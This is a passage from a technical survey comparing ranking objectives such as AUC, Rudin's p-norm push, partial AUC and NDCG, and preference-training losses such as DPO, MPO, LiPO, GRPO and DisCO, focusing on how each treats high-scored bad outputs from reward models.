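Adam and colleagues show that several methods minimise the number of good items below a threshold and differ mainly in how they set that threshold. TopPush sets it at the highest score of any bad item. *Accuracy at the Top*, by Boyd, Cortes and colleagues, uses the score that marks off a fixed fraction of all items, such as the top 5%. Its loss counts bad items above this threshold and good items below it.

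The method defines the top group as a fraction of the items because a fixed number, such as the top 20, would be a smaller share of a larger dataset. On radar data, 91% of the items in its top 5% were good, against 86% with Infinite Push. However, the loss ignores order within the top group, so it penalizes a bad item equally whether it ranks first or only just gets in.

**Partial AUC** keeps part of the ROC curve and discards the rest. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, trace the idea back to 1989 and distinguish two versions. One-way partial AUC compares all the good items with only the highest-scored fraction β of the bad ones:

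$$\text{pAUC}_\beta=1-\frac{1}{n_+k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[s(y_i^+)<s(y_{[j]}^-)\big],\qquad k=\beta n_-$$

Here $y_{[j]}^-$ is the bad item with the *j*-th highest score. Two-way partial AUC also leaves out the highest-scored good items, so it compares only the good and bad items that are hardest to tell apart.

Every pair within the chosen range still has equal weight. If the range contains only the top-scored bad output, A gets 0 and B gets 0.5. But A has only one misplaced output, so its score rises as the range widens. With three bad outputs in the range, or 0.3% of all bad outputs, A is already ahead, at 0.67 to B's 0.5. The range must therefore be very narrow to penalise a single top-scored bad output heavily.

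In *Ranking the Best Instances*, Clémençon and Vayatis (2007) want the best items to be in the top group and in the right order there. They show that a developer can't treat these as separate stages, because a scorer could fill its top group entirely with bad items and have no misordered good-bad pairs inside it. They note that minimising errors within the top group alone would find the items that are easiest to rank. Their measure, local AUC, is the share of good items that reach the top group, minus the misordered pairs inside it as a share of all good-bad pairs.

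They also object to one form of truncated AUC, which cuts off the ROC curve at a fixed fraction of all items. A better scorer lets fewer bad items into that fraction, so the measured part of the curve gets narrower and the area under it can shrink. One-way partial AUC avoids this by fixing the fraction of bad items instead.

**Discounted gain** comes from web search. Each result has a grade for its quality, and each position in the list has a weight that falls from the top down. Cossock and Zhang, in *Statistical Analysis of Bayes Optimal Subset Ranking*, define discounted cumulative gain (DCG) as

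$$\text{DCG}=\sum_i c_i\,g_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{1}{\log(1+i)}$$

where $g_i$ is the grade of the item in position *i*. Search engines often set the weights to zero after the first *k* positions. Normalised DCG, or NDCG, divides the result by the highest DCG that any order of the same items could achieve. Some researchers have brought this approach into preference training, among them Liu and Wang (2024), in *LiPO*, and Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*.

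The logarithm makes the weights fall slowly. Position 1,000 still has about a tenth of the weight of position 1, and there are far more positions low in the list than near the top. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) proves that, without a cut-off, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking function as the list grows. Better functions still score higher, but the differences become small. With 1,000 good and 1,000 bad outputs, graded 1 and 0, even a list with all the bad outputs first has an NDCG of 0.77.

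The table applies these measures to scorers A and B.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.999 | 0.90 | A |
| Share of good outputs above every bad one | 0% | 50% | B |
| Bad outputs in the top 1% of the list | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | B |
| One-way partial AUC, top 1% of bad outputs | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| NDCG, whole list | 0.993 | 0.985 | A |
| NDCG, first 10 positions | 0.78 | 1.00 | B |

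All of these except AUC put some emphasis on the top of the ranking, but they don't all give the same scorer the higher score. Whole-list NDCG is a poor choice if the concern is a single bad output in first place, because A's mistake barely lowers the NDCG score.

### Pushing bad outputs down or pulling good ones up

A misordered pair contains a bad output that scores too high and a good output that scores too low. The objective can count misordered pairs for each bad output or for each good one, and the choice affects the result only when *p* is above 1. Rudin defines the reverse height of a good output as the number of bad outputs ranked above it. Raising reverse heights to the power *p* penalises good outputs far down the list most heavily, so this version concentrates on the bottom of the ranking.

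| Order, from the top | Misordered pairs | Cost of high-scored bad outputs, *p* = 2 | Cost of low-scored good outputs, *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A: 1 bad, 1,000 good, 999 bad | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Opposite error: 999 good, 1,000 bad, 1 good | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scorer B: 500 good, 200 bad, 500 good, 800 bad | 100,000 | 50,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

An objective that pushes bad outputs down penalizes A's error a thousand times as heavily as one that pulls good outputs up, and the reverse is true for the opposite error. In an assistant, A's error might be giving the highest reward to a confident answer with an invented drug dose. The opposite error might be rating a correct answer about household chemicals below every dangerous one. Developers who care about both errors can add the two penalties together, as Rudin suggests.

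NDCG also counts the positions of good items, but it gives more weight to those near the top. A scores high for the whole list because its bad output, although in first place, moves each good output down by only one position.

None of these penalties measures harm. A bad output's height is the number of good outputs ranked below it, so even the most harmful output gets no penalty at any *p* if it ranks below every good one. (A smooth surrogate would give it a small penalty.) Multiplying each penalty by a severity rating would help when a harmful output ranks above a good one, but it would not change a penalty of zero.

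The grades in NDCG hold more information than a two-way label, but search engine developers designed them to distinguish good results from excellent ones. Cossock and Zhang mention a formula that converts a grade *s* from 1 to 5 into $(2^s-1)/31$, which makes the gap between the two best grades eight times the gap between the two worst. A scale meant to separate a slightly careless answer from a dangerous one would need its largest gaps near the bottom.

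### What a stronger push costs in data

A larger *p* makes the objective depend on fewer examples, so training needs more data to get a reliable result. Rudin proves an upper bound on the probability that a scorer does worse on new data than on its training data by more than some tolerance ε. For this bound, Rudin rescales the cost so that it lies between 0 and 1. The term that depends on *p* is

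$$\exp\!\Big[-2\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big)^{2p}n_-\Big]$$

Keeping this term constant when *p* rises by 1 requires (4/ε)² times as many bad examples, or 100 times as many at a tolerance of ε = 0.4. The term for good examples doesn't contain *p*, so the extra data must be bad examples.

This is a worst-case figure, and Rudin also proves a tighter bound for cases where no available scorer does very well. For example, if the lowest achievable error stays at 0.5, each step in *p* multiplies the requirement by 4 instead of 100. But *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time* points out that the bounds may guarantee nothing for large *p*, because the probability of failure they allow can reach 1.

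Rudin's housing experiment may show the problem. Only 35 of the dataset's 506 examples were good. On new data, with loss measured at *p* = 16, the scorer trained with the strongest push, *p* = 64, had a loss of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for one trained at *p* = 16 and 0.83 for one trained at *p* = 4. Each test set had about 12 good examples, so the difference could be due to chance.

Other top-weighted objectives have similar drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues' bound for partial AUC multiplies the number of bad examples by β, the width of the range, so halving the range has the same effect on that part of the bound as discarding half the bad examples.

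Boyd and colleagues' method has a different difficulty when the top fraction is small, because the loss then varies little with the quality of the top group. If good and bad items are equally common and the top group is 1% of the list, the loss is 0.49 when the top group is entirely good and 0.51 when it is entirely bad. With 10,000 training pairs and 95% confidence, one term of their bound already allows an error of 0.012, more than half the difference between those losses.

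An example from Rudin shows how a sample can lead to the wrong choice of scorer. Items have a single feature, *x*, and there are only two scorers, one whose score rises with *x* and one whose score falls. Of the bad items, 99.9% lie between −1 and 0, and the other 0.1% lie above 1. Of the good items, 99.9% lie between 0 and 1, and the other 0.1% lie below −1.

The rising scorer has an AUC of 0.998, but it ranks the rare bad items above every good one. The falling scorer has an AUC of 0.002, but it ranks the rare good items first, so its top-scored bad item outranks 99.9% of good items instead of all of them. The falling scorer is therefore slightly better under the infinite version of the push.

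A random sample of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of containing none of the rare items. Training on such a sample selects the rising scorer, which appears to make no mistakes. More data would correct this choice, but the scorer selected instead would put 99.8% of pairs in the wrong order to get one good item in a thousand to the top.

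## When the two objectives give different rankings

In Rudin's example, AUC and the extreme push favour different scorers only because the choice is limited to one rising and one falling scorer. A more flexible scorer could give each range of *x* its own value and rank every good item above every bad one, which would make it the best choice under both objectives.

The choice of objective therefore matters only when training doesn't reach a perfect ranking. This can happen because the model is too simple, the dataset is too small or the optimisation is incomplete. There may also be no perfect ranking to reach, because people call the same output good on one occasion and bad on another.

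### The ideal scorer for AUC

To separate these causes, theorists study the Bayes-optimal scorer, which is the one that would have the lowest loss if a developer had unlimited data and could use any scoring function. In *The risk of trivial solutions in bipartite top ranking*, Menon grants that neither assumption is realistic, but treats a poor Bayes-optimal scorer as a sign that the objective may also do badly in practice.

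For AUC, the Bayes-optimal scorer ranks outputs by η, the probability that an output is good. Suppose one output has an η of 0.9 and another 0.5, and an annotator labels each once. There is a 45% chance that the first is good and the second bad, and a 5% chance of the reverse. (Otherwise the labels match and the pair doesn't count.) Ranking the first output higher is therefore right nine times as often as it is wrong. For any two outputs, the difference between these chances is

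$$\eta_1(1-\eta_2)-\eta_2(1-\eta_1)=\eta_1-\eta_2$$

so the output with the higher η should always come first. AUC adds up separate pairs, and ranking by η gets the best result on all of them at once.

Menon and Williamson (2016) show in *Bipartite Ranking* that any strictly increasing function of η is an equally good scorer, and that outputs with the same η can go in any order. They also show that the AUC lost by misordering two outputs is proportional to the gap between their probabilities of being good. Misordering outputs with probabilities of 90% and 89% therefore loses a fortieth as much AUC as misordering outputs with probabilities of 90% and 50%.

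### Where a push leaves the ideal ranking unchanged

Menon and Williamson (2014), in *Bayes-Optimal Scorers for Bipartite Ranking*, showed that several methods that look very different have equivalent ideal solutions. Other researchers had already found some of these equivalences in special cases. Menon and Williamson's 2016 paper compares four methods:

- classifying items one at a time and ranking them by the classifier's score;
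- training a scorer on good-bad pairs;
- training a function that takes two items and predicts which is better, without giving either a score of its own;
- training a scorer with Rudin's *p*-norm push.

With the exponential loss, all four lead to a ranking by η. The ideal scorer for the push is

$$s^*(y)=\frac{1}{p+1}\log\frac{\eta(y)}{1-\eta(y)}+b$$

where *b* is any constant. The logarithm is the log-odds that the output is good. At *p* = 1 the scorer uses half the log-odds, exactly as in ordinary pairwise training. A larger *p* divides the log-odds by a larger number, which narrows the gaps between scores but leaves the order unchanged.

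For the first three methods, the equivalence requires a strictly proper loss, meaning that only the true probability minimises its expected value. The loss must also turn probabilities into scores by multiplying the log-odds by a constant. The logistic and exponential losses meet both conditions.

The result for the push requires the exponential loss and a finite set of possible items. A language model with a maximum output length meets the second condition because it has finitely many possible outputs. The loss requirement is more restrictive, because the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses are logistic. Menon and Williamson found no such formula for other losses, and the ideal scores under a push then appear to depend on the distribution of the data.

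When the conditions hold, the objectives differ only in how they rank imperfect scorers. Scorers A and B are both imperfect, and AUC and a strong push rank them in opposite orders. A developer with limited data or a limited model has to choose among scorers like these.

Menon and Williamson also describe which errors a push emphasises. For linear scorers, they cite a proof that the push with exponential loss has the same solution as a loss on single items, $e^{-s}$ for a good item and $e^{ps}/p$ for a bad one. This loss can be broken down into many yes-or-no decisions about whether an item's η exceeds a threshold, each with its own weight. At *p* = 1, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.1 have equal weight. By their formula, the weight at 0.9 is three times the weight at 0.1 when *p* = 3, and the ratio approaches nine as *p* grows.

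This emphasis did not reliably help in their experiments, which compared 18 combinations of loss and objective on four small datasets. With the exponential loss, ordinary pairwise training had a better average rank than the push on all five measures, including the number of good items ranked above every bad one. They used only five random splits of each dataset, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, the results support the push less strongly than Rudin's own experiments do.

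### How uncertain labels defeat the extreme objective

As *p* grows, every gap given by the formula above shrinks towards zero, and in the limit all outputs have the same score. Menon proves that this happens under a wide range of losses, not just the exponential loss, when the objective depends only on the top-scored bad output and no output is certain to be good.

Suppose outputs come in three equally common types, which are good with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The first type then contains 60% of all good outputs, the second 33% and the third 7%. The extreme-top risk is the largest share of good outputs that a single bad output outranks, with ties counting one half, as in AUC.

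If a scorer ranks the types correctly, the top-scored bad output comes from the 90% type. It outranks the 40% of good outputs from the other types and ties with the remaining 60%. A tie counts as half, so the risk is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70. If every output has the same score, a bad output ties with every good one and the risk is 0.50.

| Scoring | AUC | Extreme-top risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 0.856 | 0.70 |
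| 90% and 50% types tied, 10% type below | 0.767 | 0.53 |
| All three types tied | 0.500 | 0.50 |

A scorer has lower extreme-top risk the less it distinguishes between the types. Every type is sometimes bad, so the top-scored group always contains bad outputs. The risk is 1 minus half the fraction of all good outputs that fall in that group, so it is lowest when the group includes every output.

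Rudin's definition of height counts a tie as a full error. Under that rule, every scorer in this example has a risk of 1, even one that ranks the types in reverse, so the objective gives no basis for choosing among them.

Menon's theorem also covers cases where some labels are certain:

- Outputs that are certain to be good should score as high as possible.
- Outputs that are sometimes good and sometimes bad should all have exactly the same score.
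- Outputs that are certain to be bad can have any score up to and including that shared one.

An answer that every annotator rejects can therefore have the same score as one that 90% accept, without penalty. This is a serious weakness in an objective meant to keep bad outputs from ranking highly.

A finite *p* can cause the same problem more gradually. If the push uses the plain count of errors, with ties counting one half, the correct order of the three types minimizes the objective up to *p* = 6. From *p* = 7, tying the top two types gives a lower value, and from *p* = 15, tying all three does. If the labels were more certain, at 99%, 50% and 1%, the correct order would minimize the objective up to *p* = 13. Menon and Williamson prove that ranking by η is optimal for the plain count at any *p*, but their proof assumes that scores are never tied. If the exponential loss replaces the count,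 the ideal scorer gives the three types different scores at every finite *p*.

Using a simpler model doesn't avoid the problem, because even a linear scorer can give every item the same score by setting all its weights to zero. Menon points out that this remains the best solution when all labels are uncertain. Uncertain labels make a constant score optimal for scorers of any flexibility, whereas in the example from Adam and colleagues, one outlier made it optimal for a linear scorer.

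A small dataset can hide the problem. If each item appears only once, it has only one label, and a scorer may be able to separate the good items from the bad ones. As the dataset grows, the same items appear with both labels, so training moves towards the constant score and the result gets worse.

Menon shows this with four random points in a plane, none of which has more than about an 80% chance of being good. As the training set grew from 8 to 1,024 examples, the AUC of the extreme objective fell towards 0.5, the level of random guessing. In a separate test using the exact probabilities instead of a sample, the extreme objective gave the constant solution unless the labels were close to certain.

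### Menon's repair

The extreme objective can be rewritten as raising the scores of good outputs while keeping every bad output at or below zero. Lowering a bad output's score below zero doesn't improve the objective, so the best solution leaves all the uncertain outputs at zero.

Menon proposes RectTop, short for "rectified positives at the top", which adds a penalty for bad outputs that score close to zero. With a surrogate loss φ, such as the exponential, it minimises

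$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\varphi(s)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\varphi(-s)\big]\quad\text{subject to } s\le 0 \text{ for every bad output}$$

In the three-type example, simply counting errors gives the correct order a RectTop risk of 0.73 and the constant score a risk of 1.00.

Menon also gives a smooth version, which replaces the strict limit at zero with a penalty that gets steeper as *p* grows. The table shows the ideal scores for the three types under the exponential loss, shifted where needed so that the 50% type scores zero.

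| Objective | 90% type | 50% type | 10% type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise (AUC) | 1.10 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Push, *p* = 4 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Push, *p* = 64 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Extreme push | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RectTop | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Smooth RectTop, *p* = 4 | 0.44 | 0 | −1.10 |

RectTop separates the 10% type from the others but still ties the 90% and 50% types. In general, it gives the same score to all uncertain outputs whose η is at or above the average, and orders only those below it. This is odd for a method meant to improve the top of the list, although Menon notes that a small change to the loss would make it order the upper group instead. The smooth version ranks all three types correctly.

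Menon compared four methods on 14 real datasets, using linear scorers. The table gives each method's average rank, where 1 is best. TopPush compares good items only with the top-scored bad one.

| Method | AUC | Share of good items above every bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| TopPush | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| RectTop | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Smooth RectTop | 1.4 | 2.1 |

TopPush had the worst average rank for AUC, but it did not collapse to a constant score, and it did about as well as RectTop at the very top of the list. On a dataset of human activity recordings, its AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.900 for RectTop. Menon calls some of the gains modest and concedes a practical case for plain logistic regression. On datasets of this size, collapse looks like a risk to guard against rather than the usual outcome.

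### What follows for preference labels

These experiments on top-weighted objectives used ordinary classification data, so applying the results to preference training is an inference from the theory. Annotators often disagree about which of two outputs is better, and under the Bradley-Terry model they could disagree about any pair, however large the difference in reward. For example, an output whose reward is higher by 5 has a 99.3% chance of being preferred.

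If "good" means preferred and "bad" means rejected, then no output is certain to be good under this model. Menon's theorem implies that, with enough data, an extreme objective would give all outputs the same score. This might not happen in practice, because real preference datasets seldom contain the same output many times. But it could still happen if the reward model generalises well and so gives similar outputs similar scores. Two near-identical answers with opposite labels would then act much like one answer with an uncertain label.

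The theory therefore favours a moderate push for most preference data. This would narrow the reward gaps and so change the policy, because the policy's probabilities in the reinforcement learning objective depend on the reward divided by beta. With the exponential loss, raising *p* from 1 to 4 makes the ideal gaps 2.5 times smaller, so beta would also have to be 2.5 times smaller to produce the same policy.

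An extreme push makes sense only where labels are close to certain and some outputs are almost certainly good. Agreement about which outputs are bad isn't enough. Code that a developer checks with a fixed set of tests may meet this condition, since a correct program passes every time, but judgements of tone or helpfulness probably don't.

When several annotators label each output, the developer also has to decide how to combine their labels. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* compares two methods, one of which is to compute a separate AUC for each annotator and maximise the sum. The ideal scorer for this sum weights annotators unequally, by $1/[\pi(1-\pi)]$, where π is the share of outputs that the annotator approves. An annotator who approves 90% of outputs has a weight of 11.1, and one who approves half has a weight of 4. If these are the only two annotators and both are perfectly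 consistent, the more lenient one decides every disagreement.

The alternative adds up the approvals for each output and penalises each misordered pair in proportion to the difference in totals. The ideal scorer then ranks outputs by their expected number of approvals, and every annotator counts equally. The paper tested both methods on HelpSteer, a dataset of language model responses rated for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, treating each quality as an annotator. Adding up the labels gave more even AUCs for every pair of qualities tested.

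When annotators disagree about an output, adding up their approvals still leaves it partly good and partly bad, so its label is uncertain. A developer who wants to use an extreme push could instead call an output good only if every member of a fixed panel approves it. If the panel members are consistent, each output then has a definite label. But the ranking no longer distinguishes an output that all but one member approved from one that nobody approved.

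## What preference-training losses reward

Preference-training losses differ in the weight they give each bad output, meaning how quickly the loss falls as that output's score falls. Comparing these weights shows which losses behave like AUC and which give most of their weight to the highest-scored bad output.

### Pairs from a single prompt

The Bradley-Terry and DPO losses are both logistic. If the good output in a pair scores $s^+$ and the bad one $s^-$, the bad output's weight is

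$$w=\sigma(s^--s^+)$$

The weight on each pair never exceeds 1, but the weights add up if a bad output appears in several pairs. A bad output that outranks ten good ones therefore gets about ten times the weight of one that outranks a single good output by the same margin. The proportion is the same under AUC.

However, these losses only compare outputs to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores the good and bad outputs 10 and 9 for one prompt, and 2 and 1 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, so the AUC within each prompt is 1. An AUC pooled across prompts would be only 0.75, because the first prompt's bad output scores above the second prompt's good one. The Bradley-Terry loss can't correct this, since adding 8 to both scores for the second prompt would leave the loss unchanged.

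The difference doesn't matter when a policy answers one prompt at a time, but it does if a developer blocks every output that scores below 5, because this filter would pass the first prompt's bad output and block the second prompt's good one. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) adds comparisons between good and bad outputs to different prompts. Its main version gives more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar.

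### Comparing whole sets of outputs

Developers often have several good and several bad outputs for the same prompt. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) compares four set-level losses for this case. In the table below, $s_i$ is the implicit reward of a good output and $s_j$ that of a bad one. There are $n_+$ good and $n_-$ bad outputs, with mean implicit rewards $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$. $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sums of $e^s$ over the good and bad outputs.

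| Loss | Formula for one prompt | Weight of bad output *j* |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | $\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j}\log(1+e^{s_j-s_i})$ | $\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_i\sigma(s_j-s_i)$ |
| Group means | $\log(1+e^{\bar s_--\bar s_+})$ | $\frac{1}{n_-}\sigma(\bar s_--\bar s_+)$ |
| Softmax | $\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i\log(1+S_-e^{-s_i})$ | $\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_i}+S_-}$ |
| MPO | $-\log\frac{S_+}{S_++S_-}$ | $\frac{e^{s_j}}{S_++S_-}$ |

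Leng and colleagues give the slopes for good outputs, which are correct. The weights for bad outputs follow from differentiating the same formulas.

The all-pairs loss is a smooth version of AUC for one prompt. On average it gives the same update as DPO on a randomly chosen pair, but with less random variation. The group-means loss gives every bad output the same weight, whatever its score.

The softmax loss compares each good output with all the bad ones together. It adds up the exponentials of their scores, so the top-scored bad output dominates the sum. This makes the loss similar to a smooth version of TopPush, which compares every good output with the top-scored bad one.

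Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) introduced Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO) in a paper of that name. If one output is drawn from the combined set of good and bad outputs, with a chance proportional to $e^s$, MPO raises the chance that it is good. This is not quite the same as the policy's own chance of writing a good output, because $e^s$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, raised to the power beta.

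### One strong good output can be enough

MPO sums exponentials over the good outputs too, so its loss can be low even if most good outputs rank below a bad one. Suppose two good outputs score 5 and −5 and a bad one scores 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 0.007 and 1, so the good outputs make up 99.3% of the total and the MPO loss is only 0.007, even though half the good-bad pairs are in the wrong order. The table also gives the losses for the opposite case, where a good output scores 0 and two bad ones score 5 and −5.

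| Measure | Good at 5 and −5, bad at 0 | Good at 0, bad at 5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All-pairs loss | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| Group-means loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Softmax loss | 2.51 | 5.01 |
| MPO loss | 0.007 | 5.01 |

AUC, the all-pairs loss and the group-means loss don't distinguish between the two cases. MPO's loss is high when a bad output is on top and almost zero when a good one is. In the first case, MPO also barely pushes up the good output at −5, because that output contributes little to the total.

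The difference is clearer with larger sets. Leng and colleagues used eight good and eight bad outputs per prompt in some experiments. Suppose all eight good outputs score 0, one bad output scores 5 and the other seven score −5. The table gives the weight of the top-scored bad output before and after one good output's score rises to 10.

| Loss | All good outputs at 0 | One good output rises to 10 |
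|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Group means | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Softmax | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| MPO | 0.95 | 0.007 |

Under the all-pairs loss, a single bad output can't have a weight above 1/8, because the loss averages over all eight bad outputs. The group-means loss barely penalizes the error, since the seven low-scored bad outputs pull the average down. The softmax loss and MPO both put nearly all their weight on the top-scored bad output at first, but MPO stops correcting it once a single good output scores well above it, even though the other seven good outputs still rank below it.

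How much this matters depends on how the model is used. In best-of-N sampling, it may be enough to rank one good output above every bad one, as long as the policy produces it often. But if the good outputs are different kinds of acceptable answer, MPO may favour one kind and leave the rest below a bad answer.

The set-level losses in the table can give a bad output a weight of at most 1 per prompt. They are therefore much milder than a strong *p*-norm push, where a bad output's weight grows with a power of the number of good outputs it outranks.

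Two newer methods are closely related to these losses. One of them, *DGPO* (2026), takes the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores in each set and applies the logistic loss to the difference. Without its extra terms and with its scaling factors set to 1, this is the MPO formula, because $\sigma(\log S_+-\log S_-)=S_+/(S_++S_-)$. One high-scoring good output can therefore make this loss small too. DGPO's scores are average log-probabilities per token, with no reference model.

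*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphDPO, which sorts outputs into layers and compares each output with every output in the layers below it. It makes no comparisons within a layer, so it doesn't force an order on equally good outputs. With only two layers, good and bad, its formula is the same as the softmax loss.

More layers would let GraphDPO partly account for severity. If a developer sorted outputs into good, poor and dangerous, the loss would penalise the model for ranking a dangerous output above either a poor or a good one.

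### Extra weight for outliers

MPO has a weighted version that uses the reward model's ratings as well as the division into good and bad. Outputs rated above the prompt's mean form the good set and the rest form the bad set. Gupta and colleagues then add a bonus to each output's score that grows with the distance between its rating *R* and the mean:

$$s'(y)=s(y)+\alpha\,\big|R(y)-\bar R\big|$$

For example, suppose a reward model rates four outputs 10, 7, 6 and 1. The mean is 6, so the outputs rated 6 and 1 count as bad. At the start of training all four implicit rewards are zero, and ordinary MPO gives each bad output a weight of 0.25. With α set to 1, the output rated 1 has a weight of 0.72 and the output rated 6 has 0.005.

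The loss adds a constant bonus to a bad output's score. Training can't change the bonus, so the higher total leads training to push the output's real score down harder. Among the good outputs, the one rated 10 gets most of the upward push.

This version therefore concentrates on the bad outputs that the reward model rates lowest, whereas top-weighted objectives concentrate on the bad outputs that score highest. If low ratings reflect harm, the most harmful outputs get the extra weight. But a dangerous output that the reward model overrates may be rated close to the mean, where it gets little extra weight, or even above the mean, where training makes it more likely.

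Gupta and colleagues say the method is robust to noise in ratings near the middle. Noise in extreme ratings would do more damage, because the method gives the outputs with those ratings the most weight.

### Weights based on position in a list

LiPO, an influential method from 2024, takes its weights from web search. Each output has a label ψ between 0 and 1 for its quality. Liu, Qin and colleagues, who developed the method, multiply the logistic loss for each pair by

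$$\Delta_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $\tau_i$ is the output's current position when the policy's implicit rewards put the list in order. This factor is the amount by which DCG, the discounted gain measure, would change if the two outputs swapped places.

LiPO gives more weight to pairs near the top of a list. In a list of eight, a pair in positions 1 and 2 gets about 21 times the weight of a pair with the same labels in positions 7 and 8. Unlike DPO, LiPO also accounts for how much two outputs differ in quality.

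For safety, LiPO has the same drawback as search engine grades, because it gives more weight to differences between good outputs than to differences between bad ones. The gap between labels of 1.0 and 0.9 gets nearly twice the weight of the gap between 0.1 and 0.

Liu, Qin and colleagues tested LiPO on T5 models, which are small and old by current standards, with eight outputs per prompt. Human raters chose LiPO's summaries of Reddit posts as the best of three in 40% of cases, compared with 19% for the all-pairs version of DPO and 16% for a loss that fits the full ranking. On dialogues, they chose LiPO in 27% of cases and each of the other two in 20%. In a separate test, removing either the quality factor or the position factor made the results worse.

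### How GRPO resembles AUC

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model being trained writes several answers to each question, and a program scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

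Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, show that this amounts to comparing correct answers with wrong ones. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the result for a correct answer is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the result for a wrong one is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Multiplying each by how often it occurs gives the same size, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Apart from the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the objective for the question is therefore

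$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(\text{correct answer})-s(\text{wrong answer})\big]$$

where the score *s* depends on how much each token's probability has changed since the policy wrote the answer. Like AUC, this objective compares random correct answers with random wrong ones. But it averages the size of the gap instead of counting how often the gap is positive.

The square root biases training by giving very hard and very easy questions little influence. It is 0.5 for a question that the policy gets right half the time, 0.3 at 10% or 90%, and 0.1 at 1% or 99%. When Li and colleagues removed this factor in a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that the model always answered correctly rose faster.

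The bias is a particular problem for rare bad outputs. When 99% of answers are correct, each wrong answer gets about ten times the push it would get at 50%, but wrong answers are fifty times rarer, so their combined push is only a fifth as large. With eight answers per question, about 92% of groups would contain no wrong answers and so provide no training signal about the remaining errors.

A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to $p(1-p)$. Li and colleagues say that this reduces the bias without removing it, but it makes the bias stronger in relative terms. Under Dr. GRPO, a question with 90% correct answers has 36% of the weight of one with 50% correct answers, compared with 60% under GRPO.

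### DisCO's weight on high-scored wrong answers

Li and colleagues also point out the familiar weakness that AUC can be high even when the top-scored answer is wrong. In their example, one correct answer scores 0.5, one wrong answer scores 0.9, and 99 other wrong answers score 0.001, which gives an AUC of 0.99.

Their method, DisCO, drops the difficulty factor and replaces the average over wrong answers with a smooth form of partial AUC, which compares correct answers mainly with the highest-scored wrong ones. For each correct answer *i*, it maximises

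$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j e^{(s_j-s_i)/\tau}\Big)$$

The weight of wrong answer *j* is $e^{s_j/\tau}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the wrong answers. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring wrong answer, and a large τ spreads it almost evenly. In the example above, the wrong answer that scores 0.9 has 99% of the weight when τ is 0.1, but only 2.4% when τ is 1, close to the 1% it would get from an even split.

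The extra weight was probably small, given the τ values in the experiments. One version of DisCO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and sets τ to 10. A wrong answer that averages −0.1 per token gets only 5% more weight than one that averages −0.6. The other version uses the ratio of new to old token probabilities and sets τ to 1. These ratios all start at 1 for each new batch of answers, so the weights start out equal.

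DisCO nevertheless did better than GRPO. Li and colleagues trained two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 maths problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% accuracy with DisCO, against 45.7% with GRPO and 47.3% with DAPO, a GRPO variant. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.7% with the better version of DisCO, against 59.2% with GRPO.

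A basic version of DisCO, without the extra weight on high-scored wrong answers, also beat these other methods. Both versions remove GRPO's cap on the probability ratios and limit how far the policy can move in each step. The full version did better than the basic one on average in every setting tested, but the weights differed so little that the extra weight probably explains only a small part of DisCO's lead over GRPO.

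### Using AUC to correct overconfidence

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) use AUC to measure whether a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. They measure confidence as the average log-probability per token, calculate AUC separately for each question, and take the mean. During GRPO training, accuracy rose while this AUC fell.

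They explain the fall by writing GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation, as a pairwise loss. Its surrogate is −*m*, where *m* is the correct answer's score minus the wrong one's. Every pair therefore has the same weight, whether it is badly misordered or already well separated.

This surrogate isn't consistent with AUC. In the example with good outputs at 5 and −5 and a bad one at 0, raising the 5 to 20 would improve the linear loss without correcting the misordered pair. The basic version of DisCO uses the same linear surrogate, so it has the same weakness.

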